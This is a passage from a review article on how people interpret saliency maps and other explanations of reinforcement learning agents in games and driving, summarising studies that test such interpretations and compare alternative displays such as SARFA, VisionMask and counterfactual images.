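The 7.1% comes from only three driving scenes, while the other two shares come from 50. Even so, the difference between the second and third agents is large, although their accuracy is almost the same. The researchers attribute the differences in attention to the rewards, since an agent that gets no reward for following the route has little reason to monitor it.

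The same study illustrates how much a measure of spread depends on what counts as one object. Its agents receive 280 pieces of information about each scene, 200 of which describe points on the road. An agent that gave every piece equal attention would give the road 71% of the total. Grouped into the study's five categories (the agent's own car, other road users, the road, traffic lights and the route), this even attention has an entropy of 1.33 bits out of a possible 2.32, so the agent would appear to be concentrating on the road.

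Attention also changes with the situation. In the 16 scenes where the third agent reacted most clearly to danger, the share of its attention on other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk of collision to 6.8% at high risk. If a viewer compares two agents in different situations, any difference in their attention may come from the situations rather than the agents.

Spread may be more informative when comparing different outputs of the same network. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studies robot control models that plan several movements at once. Attention is concentrated for the first movements and becomes more spread out for later ones, until it levels off. The paper tests whether entropy, a measure of this spread, can serve as a proxy for errors in the planned movements. If it can, wide spread would be a warning sign, but only relative to the same model's usual behaviour.

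### Comparing agents with expert players

Guo and colleagues used the gaze of expert players as the standard for what an agent should attend to. Because recorded gaze does not cover the situations that agents get into and experts avoid, they trained a separate network on eye-tracking data to predict where an expert would look. They compared its predictions with blurring maps from agents at different stages of training in six Atari games.

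As training went on, the agents' maps became more like expert gaze, and this similarity correlated with the game score (0.81 on average). Similarity to a map of visually conspicuous features, such as strong colours and edges, had a correlation of −0.26 with the score, so better agents did not simply respond more to whatever stood out.

Two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Comparing different training methods partly avoids this problem. For agents trained with six other methods, Guo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.63 between game score and similarity to expert gaze. The average covers five games, because most of the methods scored zero in the sixth, Montezuma's Revenge.

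One of their two measures of similarity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is designed to penalise an agent mainly for missing what the expert looks at. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

D = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where qᵢ is the expert's share of attention on object i and pᵢ is the agent's. (The base of the logarithm only changes the unit.) If an expert looks only at the ball, D depends only on the agent's share for the ball. The table applies both measures to the invented Breakout agents.

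| Agent | Attention on the ball | Attention on the score display | Entropy | Divergence from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Focused on the ball | 85% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Focused on the score display | 5% | 85% | 0.85 | 4.32 |

Entropy cannot distinguish the two focused agents. The divergence can, and it places the agent with even attention between them because that agent at least responds substantially to the ball.

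Guo and colleagues also found that people typically attend to fewer regions than agents do. They suggest training agents to attend to the places where experts look, without penalising them for attending elsewhere, since experts may also be thinking about places they aren't looking at. By this standard, a broad map is not a fault if it includes the regions that matter.

Attending to more things can still hurt an agent's play. In Seaquest, the submarine slowly runs out of oxygen, and a bar at the bottom of the screen shows how much is left. In one frame, an enemy was approaching from the left. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.9 focused on the enemy, as human players did. Agents trained with higher discount factors, which give more weight to distant rewards, attended to the oxygen bar. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 scored 15% more than the one with 0.99, even though a viewer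 might admire an agent that monitors its oxygen.

Even a map that closely resembles expert gaze does not guarantee a good move. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention was less like the experts' in these frames than in ordinary play, which suggests they had missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, it was more like the experts'. One Ms. Pac-Man agent responded to both Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, much as a person would, and then ran into the ghost. In Breakout, one agent lost the ball when its map showed no response to it, and another lost a ball it could still have reached, although the map highlighted it.

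### Following attention through training

Throughout training, Beylier and colleagues calculated the share of relevance that each object received on a fixed set of frames, without using a human standard. Because the frames stayed the same, any change in the shares had to come from the network. They trained ten agents with each of four learning methods: DQN, which estimates Q-values; QR-DQN, which estimates the range of possible returns; and A2C and PPO, which use an actor and a critic.

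In Breakout, agents trained with all four methods initially shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN agents then shifted back towards the bricks, which eventually received about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents.

Attention to the bricks can look widely spread on a heatmap because the wall stretches across the whole screen. In Beylier and colleagues' measure, the same pattern is concentrated on one object out of four. The meaning of "spread" can therefore depend on whether the viewer thinks in terms of screen area or objects.

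The final shares did not match the scores. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points, even though QR-DQN's attention was very different from that of the other two. DQN reached only about 200. In all four Atari games tested, agents trained with the same method had more similar attention than agents trained with different methods, even when they performed equally well.

The difference mattered when the researchers changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost their entire score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of them. A viewer could not have told from the scores in the original game that QR-DQN was so fragile. A saliency map could have led the viewer to suspect it, but confirming it required the colour change.

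Both researchers' and non-experts' interpretations need such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps of agents and found that many conclusions were subjective or impossible to disprove. They also warn that researchers' expectations strongly influence what they see in the maps. A prediction such as "this agent will fail if the bricks change colour" is much easier to test than a description such as "this agent is alert".

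### A second ball that earns nothing

The clearest example of useless attention in a trained agent comes from one of three versions of Pong that Beylier and colleagues made. The first had the usual single ball. The second added a distractor ball that never earned or lost any points. In the third, the agent gained a point each time it returned the second ball and lost one each time it missed it.

In all three versions, the agents' attention centred first on the displayed scores, then on the moving balls, then on the opponent's paddle and finally on the agent's own paddle. An agent early in training can therefore focus its attention on something useless rather than spread it everywhere. Attention to the agent's own paddle appeared late, at about the time performance improved. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) had reported the same late change in a shorter paper on this experiment, *Revealing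 the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*. The timing does not show whether the change in attention caused the improvement.

By the end of training, agents in the distractor version attended mostly to the ball that earned points, but they had not learned to ignore the worthless one. To test whether this affected their play, the researchers ran 100 trials in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents most often went for the ball they had attended to more. Agents from the distractor version usually chose the useful ball but sometimes still played the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences, so the agents were not simply choosing by colour.

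Someone watching an ordinary game with a saliency map would see the agent respond to both balls and could take this as a sign that it was tracking everything. The agent would have done better to ignore the second ball, because it earned nothing. A viewer would need to know this to recognise the mistake from the map, and it is hard to tell by watching because the two balls move in much the same way.

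## What other wrong conclusions do viewers draw?

Viewers can also wrongly assume that a map shows where the agent is looking, that the agent cannot see the dark areas, or that it understands the bright areas as a human would. Most of the documented examples come from researchers, because lay viewers do not publish their interpretations.

### A heatmap taken for a gaze

Anderson and colleagues told their participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". They made this comparison deliberately, because they expected the maps to let people infer the agent's intentions from its gaze. They also chose a colour scale that had worked well in an earlier study of displaying players' eye movements.

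A person's gaze hints at their intentions because people tend to look at something before acting on it, and have to look away from other things to do so. The agent's network, however, receives the whole state at once. The maps in this game also separated an object's properties, which gaze can't do. Each map measured the effect of changing one property, so a fort could be bright on the size map and dark on the health map for the same decision.

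The study did not test a different description of the maps, so it cannot show how much the comparison misled people. In the Pacman study by Huber and colleagues, one participant thought the agent attended mostly to what was ahead of it and partly to what was on either side. This was a fair account of where the agent got its information. Interpreting a map as the agent's gaze becomes a mistake when viewers also infer what usually goes with looking, such as an intention or a lapse of concentration.

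Researchers also read human-like attention and feelings into saliency maps. For *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents, 46 claims in total. All 11 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus. Seventeen of the claims came from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, which calls the highlighted regions the agent's left and right "gaze". In the racing game Enduro, the agent has to overtake a set number of cars. When 13 were left, the highlighting moved from the cars to the counter, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the agent "celebrates in advance". A simpler explanation is that the counter affects the network's output more as it approaches zero.

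### Dark objects the agent may still use

A viewer who treats a saliency map as the agent's gaze would assume that the agent had not noticed an object the map leaves dark. One of the 46 claims concerns Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The map highlighted nearby cars and left a distant line of cars dark, and the researchers wrote that the agent "correctly ignores them". The map is reasonable evidence that the distant cars had little effect on the output in that frame, but it does not show that the network failed to register them.

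An agent with a memory may already have an object's position stored there, which could explain why the ball was dark before the winning shot in Pong. To study memory directly, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the numbers in the agent's memory by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. An ordinary map may therefore omit the most just when viewers are most interested. The researchers call this result preliminary, since the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that point.

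An object can also be dark on the map because something else on the screen gives the same information. In Pong, the built-in opponent follows the ball, so its paddle shows roughly how high the ball is. If an agent could rely on either object whenever the other was blurred, blurring only one would change nothing. Both would then be dark, even though the agent needs at least one of them.

The scale of the agent's output also affects saliency. The survey also reports that Van der Wal and colleagues (2018) found that masking any part of the image hardly affected a driving agent with continuous outputs, such as how hard to brake. They suggested that the changes in output were too small to register even when their consequences were large. If masking a car changed the braking from 0.3 to 0, the squared formula would give a saliency of only ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, even though the agent would no longer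 brake.

The evidence for this misreading comes from researchers' captions and logical argument. Lay viewers in the user studies were not asked what they thought a dark object meant.

### Bright objects the agent may not understand

In Seaquest, the player's submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) wrote of one agent that a diver was "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". The highlight on the diver and the agent's shot at it are observations, but the misunderstanding is a guess about the network's concepts. The agent may have no separate categories for divers and enemies, and may fire at whatever is in front of it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove such a claim wrong.

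A map can look sensible and still give the wrong impression of how the agent plays. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a standard Pong agent that scored well. Its map highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is where a person would look too. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, the agent could no longer catch the ball, although a person could keep playing by watching it.

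Delfosse and colleagues explain that an agent can learn to position its paddle based on the opponent's, because the opponent constantly follows the ball. The map had correctly shown that the opponent's paddle mattered, but good players also watch their opponents, so a viewer had no reason to suspect a shortcut. The researchers corrected the behaviour in a different kind of agent, which chooses actions using named quantities such as the distance between two objects. They removed the quantities that involved the opponent's position, so the agent had to use the ball.

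Researchers made the mistake in this example, but lay viewers are probably at least as likely to make it, since the observers studied by Hilpert and colleagues credited agents with goals and knowledge even without saliency maps.

### Maps that hardly depend on the action

Someone who sees a map while an agent turns left will probably assume the map shows why the agent turned. Huber and colleagues checked whether their maps contained this information.

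Their Pacman network has three convolutional layers, which process the image, followed by two fully connected layers. The last layer outputs a Q-value for each of the nine actions. The researchers replaced the learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the last, and made a new map after each step. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change further with each step. They ran this test on 1,000 states and compared the maps using three measures of similarity.

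The maps depended on the learned weights overall, but too little on those in the fully connected layers. This is a serious limitation because the Q-values for all nine actions share every layer before the last. If a map changes little when the last layer's weights are randomized, it can contain little information about why "left" had a higher Q-value than "right".

The researchers note that people find an explanation more useful when it distinguishes between possible decisions. Some of the weak results in their user study may therefore be due to the maps rather than the viewers.

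The blurring method has a similar problem. Huber, Limmer and André ran the same check on five perturbation methods in four games (*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, 2021). The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method depended little on the output layer. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. The maps depended much more on the output layer when they measured only the change in the chosen action's output, instead of adding up the changes for all actions.

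The agents in this benchmark were deep Q-networks. Their Q-values combine how good the situation is with how much better or worse each action is than the others. The invented numbers below show how this can mislead a viewer.

| Hidden object | Q-values (left, stay, right) | Saliency from all actions | Change for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 9, 8 | – | – |
| Score display | 7, 6, 5 | 13.5 | 3 |
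| Ghost | 9, 10, 8 | 1 | 1 |

Hiding the score display lowers the agent's estimate of its whole situation, but "left" is still the best action. Hiding the ghost changes the decision from "left" to "stay". Yet the usual formula gives the score display 13.5 times the saliency of the ghost, and even a map of the chosen action alone gives it three times as much. In the benchmark, four of the five methods regularly highlighted the score. The exception, SARFA, is designed to isolate what is specific to the chosen action.

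Huber, Limmer and André also tested whether the highlighted pixels drove the agent's choice. They hid the whole frame, then uncovered its pixels in order from most to least salient. If a map is accurate, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. When they hid the pixels with random noise, none of the methods in their main comparison beat randomly generated maps in Frostbite or Space Invaders. When they used black instead, every method beat the random maps in both games. Whether a map explains an action can therefore depend on how the pixels were hidden, which viewers never see.

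These tests show that the conclusion is unsafe, but they involved no viewers, so they cannot show how many people draw it.

### Maps that look human

Viewers may wrongly trust a map because it highlights what a person would look at. *From Scene to Object* (Ke, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a driving study, suggests that people are poor judges even of whether a map shows human attention. It presents a model that predicts where a driver would look in a road scene. The model does not use reinforcement learning, and its maps do not explain a driving decision.

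Twenty people viewed 120 heatmaps laid over road scenes. Half came from recordings of real drivers' eye movements and half from the model. Participants attributed 88.22% of the model's maps to human drivers, but only 55.86% of the maps that did come from drivers. Overall, they were right about 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The instructions may have contributed to this result because they asked people to judge whether the attention fitted the logic of a real driver, which favours tidy maps centred on obvious hazards. Real gaze can be less tidy, since drivers also glance at things that turn out not to matter. Ke and colleagues present the result as a success and say the generated maps appeared "even more rational" than the real ones. The result also means that viewers judged the maps by how they thought attention ought to look, which was a poor guide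 to where the maps came from. An agent's map could gain people's trust in the same way, although the study did not test this.

Researchers sometimes use human judgement as a standard too. Puri and colleagues (2020), who developed SARFA, asked chess experts which pieces mattered in a set of puzzles and checked whether the maps highlighted the same ones. Huber, Limmer and André point out that this measures agreement with human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's. They add that user studies on their own might only measure how convincing a map looks.

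Resemblance to human attention still carries some information, given the correlation Guo and colleagues found between human-like maps and game scores.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

Forty of the 46 claims in the survey used the agent's focus to explain its behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further evidence, and none of the 30 based on gradient maps or attention layers did. Many of the claims come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues, so the survey partly reflects their habits, but leaving that paper out raises the share of claims with further evidence only from 7% to 10%.

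Atrey and colleagues use a causal diagram to show where such explanations can go wrong. In simplified form, it is:

game state → pixels → network output → action → next game state

Viewers see a bright patch and a behaviour, and infer that the agent has learned a concept from the game, such as "tunnel" or "nearby enemy". Many different concepts could produce the same patch. Saliency methods also usually change the pixels directly, without changing the game state, which holds the facts the game draws from, such as where each enemy is. This can produce pictures that the game would never draw, such as a smudged ball, and the network's response to them may mean little.

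The researchers recommend testing a claim by changing the game state and letting the game render the new image. A good test keeps the concept in question intact, for example by moving a tunnel sideways without changing its shape. They also recommend specifying in each claim which object is salient, what the agent has learned about it, and what behaviour results. This makes it easier to find a test that the claim could fail.

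They applied this approach to agents they had trained to play Breakout and Amidar, using a version of the games in which they could move any object. They tested three of their own claims, which they had based on watching saliency maps of the agents' play.

### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

In one Breakout frame, the map strongly highlighted a tunnel through the bricks. Many people believe that good Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. If this agent had learned this, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it. Instead, the highlighting on the tunnel became fainter when they shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

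The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's location. This is evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels, but the agent might still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The test cannot show whether it does, because it measured the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover all the passages of a maze while avoiding enemies. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since the game unfolds in the same way each time and the score could tell the agent how far it had got. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

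- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier. Resets and random numbers reduced it the most. Yet the score's saliency stayed close to its pattern in the original game. Across the three mapping methods, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

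The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent. But it looked much the same whether the agent was playing fairly well or badly, and a viewer could not have used it to tell how the agent used the score.

The last claim was that the agent had learned to notice and avoid nearby enemies. It was based on enemies seeming brighter when they were close. The researchers measured the distance and saliency of the game's five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer and further away. The table gives the range of correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies. A negative number means closer enemies were brighter.

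| Type of map | Ordinary play | After moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole objects masked | −0.28 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Patches blurred | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradients | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 |

(For one enemy, the paper prints a correlation of −0.298 with masked objects, but the p-value beside it fits −0.030, which is the figure used here.)

In the blurring maps, all five enemies tended to be somewhat brighter when they were close to the player, so a viewer who noticed this in ordinary play would have been right. Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that distance and saliency were not correlated is therefore too strong for these maps. But the viewer would have been wrong to think that closeness caused the brightness, because the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. Something else may have changed along with distance in ordinary play,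 such as the part of the maze the player was in.

These three claims about two agents show that people who understand the method can watch an agent closely and still form a plausible explanation that a direct test does not support. The sample is too small to show how often such explanations fail.

### Using a map to choose a test

Atrey and colleagues still see saliency maps as useful for exploring an agent and finding hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. Beylier and colleagues, who ran one such test by recolouring bricks, likewise describe exploration as the main use of these maps so far.

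Two of the three tested claims in the survey come from Annasamy and Sycara (2019). Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions. When they added one pellet next to a path the agent had followed during training, it left the pellet uneaten and repeated the moves it had learned. In Space Invaders, their agent tended to shoot from the far left, which helped it clear a triangular formation of ships. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

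The third tested claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) confirmed this by letting the agent play several games of unmodified Seaquest, in which it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions with enemies.

Researchers can make controlled changes only in a game they can edit. The results are harder to interpret when an agent has a memory, because earlier changes can affect how it responds to later ones. A non-expert who only has a video cannot move a pellet or hide a paddle, but can still use an impression to make a prediction and look for moments that contradict it. For the maps made by masking whole objects, the recorded frames gave little support to the claim about nearby enemies even before the researchers moved anything.

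## Which changes to the display help viewers?

The display causes some of these misreadings, so a better one might prevent them. Researchers have computed maps for a single action, trained maps to match human annotations, and replaced maps with pictures of a changed situation. They have measured success in different ways, from puzzle scores to stated preferences. For someone who has to rely on an agent, the useful measure is whether viewers answer more questions about that agent correctly with the new display.

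### Maps for a single action

An ordinary blurring map can highlight an object that affects every action equally more strongly than the one that decided the move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish uses a bishop to trap the opponent's rook and queen. Stockfish's own queen plays no part in the plan, but the older methods highlight it because removing it changes the value of every move.

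Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summed over all actions b.

The *specificity* term is the drop in the chosen action's share when an object disappears, Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a). If every Q-value falls by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. The *relevance* term, K, penalises objects whose removal rearranges the other actions among themselves. SARFA computes the shares of the other actions alone, before and after the removal, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between them. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D). The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two terms,

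S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either term is low.

The table uses the same invented agent as before, which chose "left" with Q-values of 10 for left, 9 for staying and 8 for right. This time the example includes a second ghost.

| Hidden object | New Q-values (left, stay, right) | Δp | K | SARFA saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 7, 6, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First ghost | 9, 10, 8 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
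| Second ghost | 10, 9, 11 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Unlike the usual formula, SARFA leaves the score display dark. Hiding either ghost reduces the share of "left" by the same amount, but hiding the second does so by making "right" the best move, so SARFA assigns that ghost lower saliency. This choice is questionable, because a viewer who wonders why the agent did not go right would want to see that ghost. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA, like other perturbation methods, cannot highlight an empty square, and that it tests objects one at a time.

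In a test of saliency maps, 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000, far above beginner level, tried to solve 15 puzzles. Each puzzle was shown either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Display | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Formula of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Formula of Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

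Players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map, so highlighting the wrong pieces can hurt their performance. The paper's text doesn't match these figures. It describes the maps based on Iyer and colleagues' formula as marginally better than none, and puts SARFA's advantage over existing maps at nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time. The paper reports no significance test.

The players were also answering questions about chess, not about the engine. A strong engine's move is normally the solution to a puzzle, so a map of the pieces behind that move gives players a hint they can use without learning how the engine decides. The version of Stockfish in the study also isn't a reinforcement learning agent, since it searches through possible moves and scores positions with a heuristic.

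Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, have a second network learn the maps. Their system, VisionMask, takes a game screen and produces one map for each action the agent could take. During training, it keeps the highlighted part of the screen, fills the rest with background, and gives the result to the agent, whose own weights stay fixed. The training rewards four properties:

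- The map for the chosen action leads the agent to choose that action.
- The maps for other actions steer the agent away from it.
- The parts that a map leaves out give the agent no reason to prefer any action.
- Each map covers only a small part of the screen.

With VisionMask, a viewer could compare the map for "left" with the map for "jump". When the agent received only the highlighted part of each test frame, it took its original action in 88% to almost 100% of frames in six games. In Super Mario Bros, it did so in 95.9% of frames, compared with 16.9% for both SARFA and the blurring method. VisionMask is trained for almost exactly this test, so its lead is unsurprising. In a second test, which uncovered the pixels from most to least salient, VisionMask scored 67.6 against SARFA's 21.4 in Super Mario Bros, but the two were about level in a highway simulation (25.8 against 25.6).

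A high score on either test means the highlighted part is enough to produce the action, but the agent may still have relied on something else in the full frame. Removing a highlighted object is more informative, and Zuo and colleagues show several examples. In one, Mario moves left to avoid a piranha plant but jumps right once the plant is removed.

The human study of VisionMask did not test whether viewers learned anything from its maps, so it does not support the paper's claim that VisionMask "significantly improves human understanding." In the study, 63 people saw nine game situations with VisionMask's maps and answered yes-or-no questions about whether the explanation was reasonable and matched their own understanding. More than 89% of participants found the maps helpful. No comparison group saw other maps or no maps, and the questions had no right or wrong answers.

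### Maps trained to match people

A map can also confuse viewers by highlighting things that no person would look at. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) address this in *Learning to Explain* by changing the agent. People mark and label the important parts of some game frames, for example as "ball" or "opponent". A helper network learns to imitate these annotations, so nobody has to annotate the millions of frames the agent sees in training.

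The agent, called Concept-PPO, divides the screen into patches. One part of its network masks patches that should not matter, and another links the remaining patches to the labelled concepts. Training minimises

L = L_RL + ψ L_expl,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_expl measures how far the agent's masks and labels differ from the helper's, and ψ sets the weight of this second goal. The resulting map has a different colour for each concept.

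The annotations seem to have helped the agent learn. After 5 million steps, Concept-PPO scored 18% to 76% more than a standard agent in five Atari games and about the same in Pong. Each score is an average over five test games. Masking irrelevant parts of the screen may have made the task easier.

Ji and colleagues recruited 30 people online to compare Concept-PPO's maps with a gradient map, a blurring map and a built-in attention layer in three games. Participants chose the objects they considered most important for playing, then watched videos with the maps and named the objects they thought the agent was focusing on. For each question, the researchers listed the objects that more than half of the participants named. They then divided the number of objects on both lists by the number on either. Concept-PPO scored a perfect 1 in Pong and Space Invaders and 0.67 in BattleZone, a tank game.

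This score measures whether the agent appears to look where people would. The procedure favoured Concept-PPO because participants learned, before answering, which objects it had been trained to focus on and which colour stood for each. By the percentages in the paper, the gradient map of Pong would also score 1. In BattleZone, 75% of participants thought the crosshair was important, but only 20% thought Concept-PPO focused on it. The crosshair was not one of the objects the annotators had chosen.

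Agreement with people can make a map more accurate if the training changes what information the agent uses. In Concept-PPO, the weights affect the agent's decisions. Its actions depend on the masked patches, so a patch with a weight near zero should contribute little. Ji and colleagues also prove that lowering a concept's weight never brings the action scores closer to those the concept alone would produce.

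But the training also rewards the agent for highlighting the approved objects whether or not it uses them well. In Pong, Concept-PPO learned to highlight the ball and both paddles. The map of Delfosse and colleagues' agent highlighted the same objects, and that agent turned out to depend on the opponent's paddle. Concept-PPO's human-looking map could hide the same shortcut. Finding out would require hiding an object to see whether the agent still plays well, or asking viewers to predict the result, and the user study did neither.

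### A changed situation

A counterfactual explanation shows viewers a change to the scene that would alter the agent's action, which they would have to imagine if they had only a saliency map. Suppose a Pacman agent takes a long route to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have learned the shorter route. If it takes the shorter route once the ghost is removed, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

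*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to produce such images for Atari agents. An encoder compresses the game screen and is trained to discard information that reveals the agent's action. A generator then rebuilds the screen from this compressed version and a list of action probabilities. If "move right" has the highest probability, the generator should produce a screen that fits that action. Viewers see the original screen, the changed screen and a third image that highlights the differences.

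They tested the images on 60 people at Oregon State University who were not experts in machine learning. About half were undergraduates and the rest came from the local community. Everyone played Space Invaders for five minutes, then watched one game by a normal agent and one by a flawed agent that could not see its own ship. The two agents had almost equal average scores, and people could not tell them apart by watching. Participants then said which agent they thought was malfunctioning and what they thought it could not see.

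They then studied ten explanations for each agent and ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Half the participants saw the generated images, and the other half saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently. Finally, everyone saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the first questions again.

| Explanation | Correct agent before | Correct agent after | Correct flaw after |
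|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60% |
| Similar real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17% |

Nobody in the first group had identified the flaw before seeing the explanations. Unlike the Breakout survey, this study had two groups that both answered twice, and only one improved. A difference as large as 27 against 14 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. (One passage of the paper also credits the real frames with a significant improvement, which contradicts its table.)

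The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, for example because a new game had started, and some participants could not tell which differences mattered. The generated images made the flaw easier to see because the flawed agent's ship never moved. Olson and colleagues had also adjusted the generator for the flawed agent to make its changes more visible, which may have made the two agents easier to tell apart.

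The study did not include saliency maps, but its image of highlighted differences resembles one. For 34% of the generated explanations, participants said they had mostly used the highlights, which was the most common answer. The generated images may have succeeded partly because the highlights look like a saliency map but have a clearer meaning, since each one marks something that changed.

The images helped even though they were often inaccurate. When Huber and colleagues fed images made by this method back to the two Space Invaders agents in *GANterfactual-RL*, the agents chose the intended action only 18% and 17% of the time. An image can therefore misrepresent what would change the agent's action and still correctly show that the agent ignores an object.

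Huber and colleagues proposed a simpler generator based on image translation, which can turn a photo of a horse into one of a zebra. It treats screens where the agent goes left as one kind of picture and screens where it goes right as another, and learns to convert between them with as few changes as possible. The Space Invaders agents took the intended action on 70% and 53% of the generated images, and three Pacman agents did so on 46% to 59%.

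They then tested whether counterfactuals help viewers work out an agent's strategy, which is harder than spotting a broken agent. The Pacman agents had been trained with different rewards to eat blue ghosts, collect power pills or stay away from ghosts. The 81 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, saw five still images of each agent's play, selected with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Two groups could also move a slider that turned each image into a counterfactual. For each agent, participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy and earned a point if they chose the right one and no wrong ones.

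The average was 0.80 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older generator and 1.65 with the new one. The difference between 0.80 and 1.65 was significant (p = .001), but the researchers' exclusions may have inflated it. They recruited 30 people per group and kept all 30 in the group without counterfactuals, but only 23 in the group with the new generator. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could not apply to the group that had none. The group with the new generator may therefore have been more attentive on average.

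Counterfactuals did not help participants choose the agent that would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues explain that people also need to know which strategy suits the goal. Many assume an agent that survives longer will score more, but in Pacman an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts.

The researchers put their participants' score at 50% of the possible points for picking objects, compared with 37% for participants with maps in the earlier saliency study. The studies differed in their agents, scoring rules and use of video, so the comparison is weak evidence about which explanation is better.

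*SAFE-RL* (2024) combines the two approaches by using a saliency map to decide where to change the image. In its Pong example, adding a ball closer to the paddle changes the agent's action from "down" to "up". The paper includes no user study.

### What the agent expected to find

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts how the world will change after an action. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, use one to answer a viewer who expected the agent to do something else:

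1. The viewer names the expected action.
2. The world model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, works back from that state to the one in which the agent would have chosen the expected action.

The viewer sees this last image beside the real situation. In the researchers' example, a warehouse robot ignores a pallet because it is the wrong colour. Someone who learns this can change the pallet without retraining the robot.

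In the study, agents made coffee in a small, Minecraft-like world. The recipes included ingredients such as lava so that participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers deliberately overfit the agents to a fixed layout, then removed, moved or blocked an object, which made the agents fail or work inefficiently.

The 70 participants, aged 19 to 73, came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They watched a video of each failure, saw four snapshots from it and tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess would be right one time in 16. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with an image of what the agent had expected.

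Participants with these images identified 64.9% of the causes, compared with 26.5% for those without, and did better in all four scenarios. In the hardest scenario, where an object the recipe did not need was removed, 27.0% of participants with the images identified the cause, compared with 3.0% of those without. Participants with the images took no longer and reported less mental effort.

This is a large improvement in correct answers, but the task suited the explanation unusually well. An agent that has encountered only one layout tends to act as if the layout never changes, so participants could find the cause by comparing two pictures. A plain picture of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, but the study had no group that saw one. It also had no group that saw saliency maps, and it did not test whether participants could get the agent to succeed by changing the kitchen.

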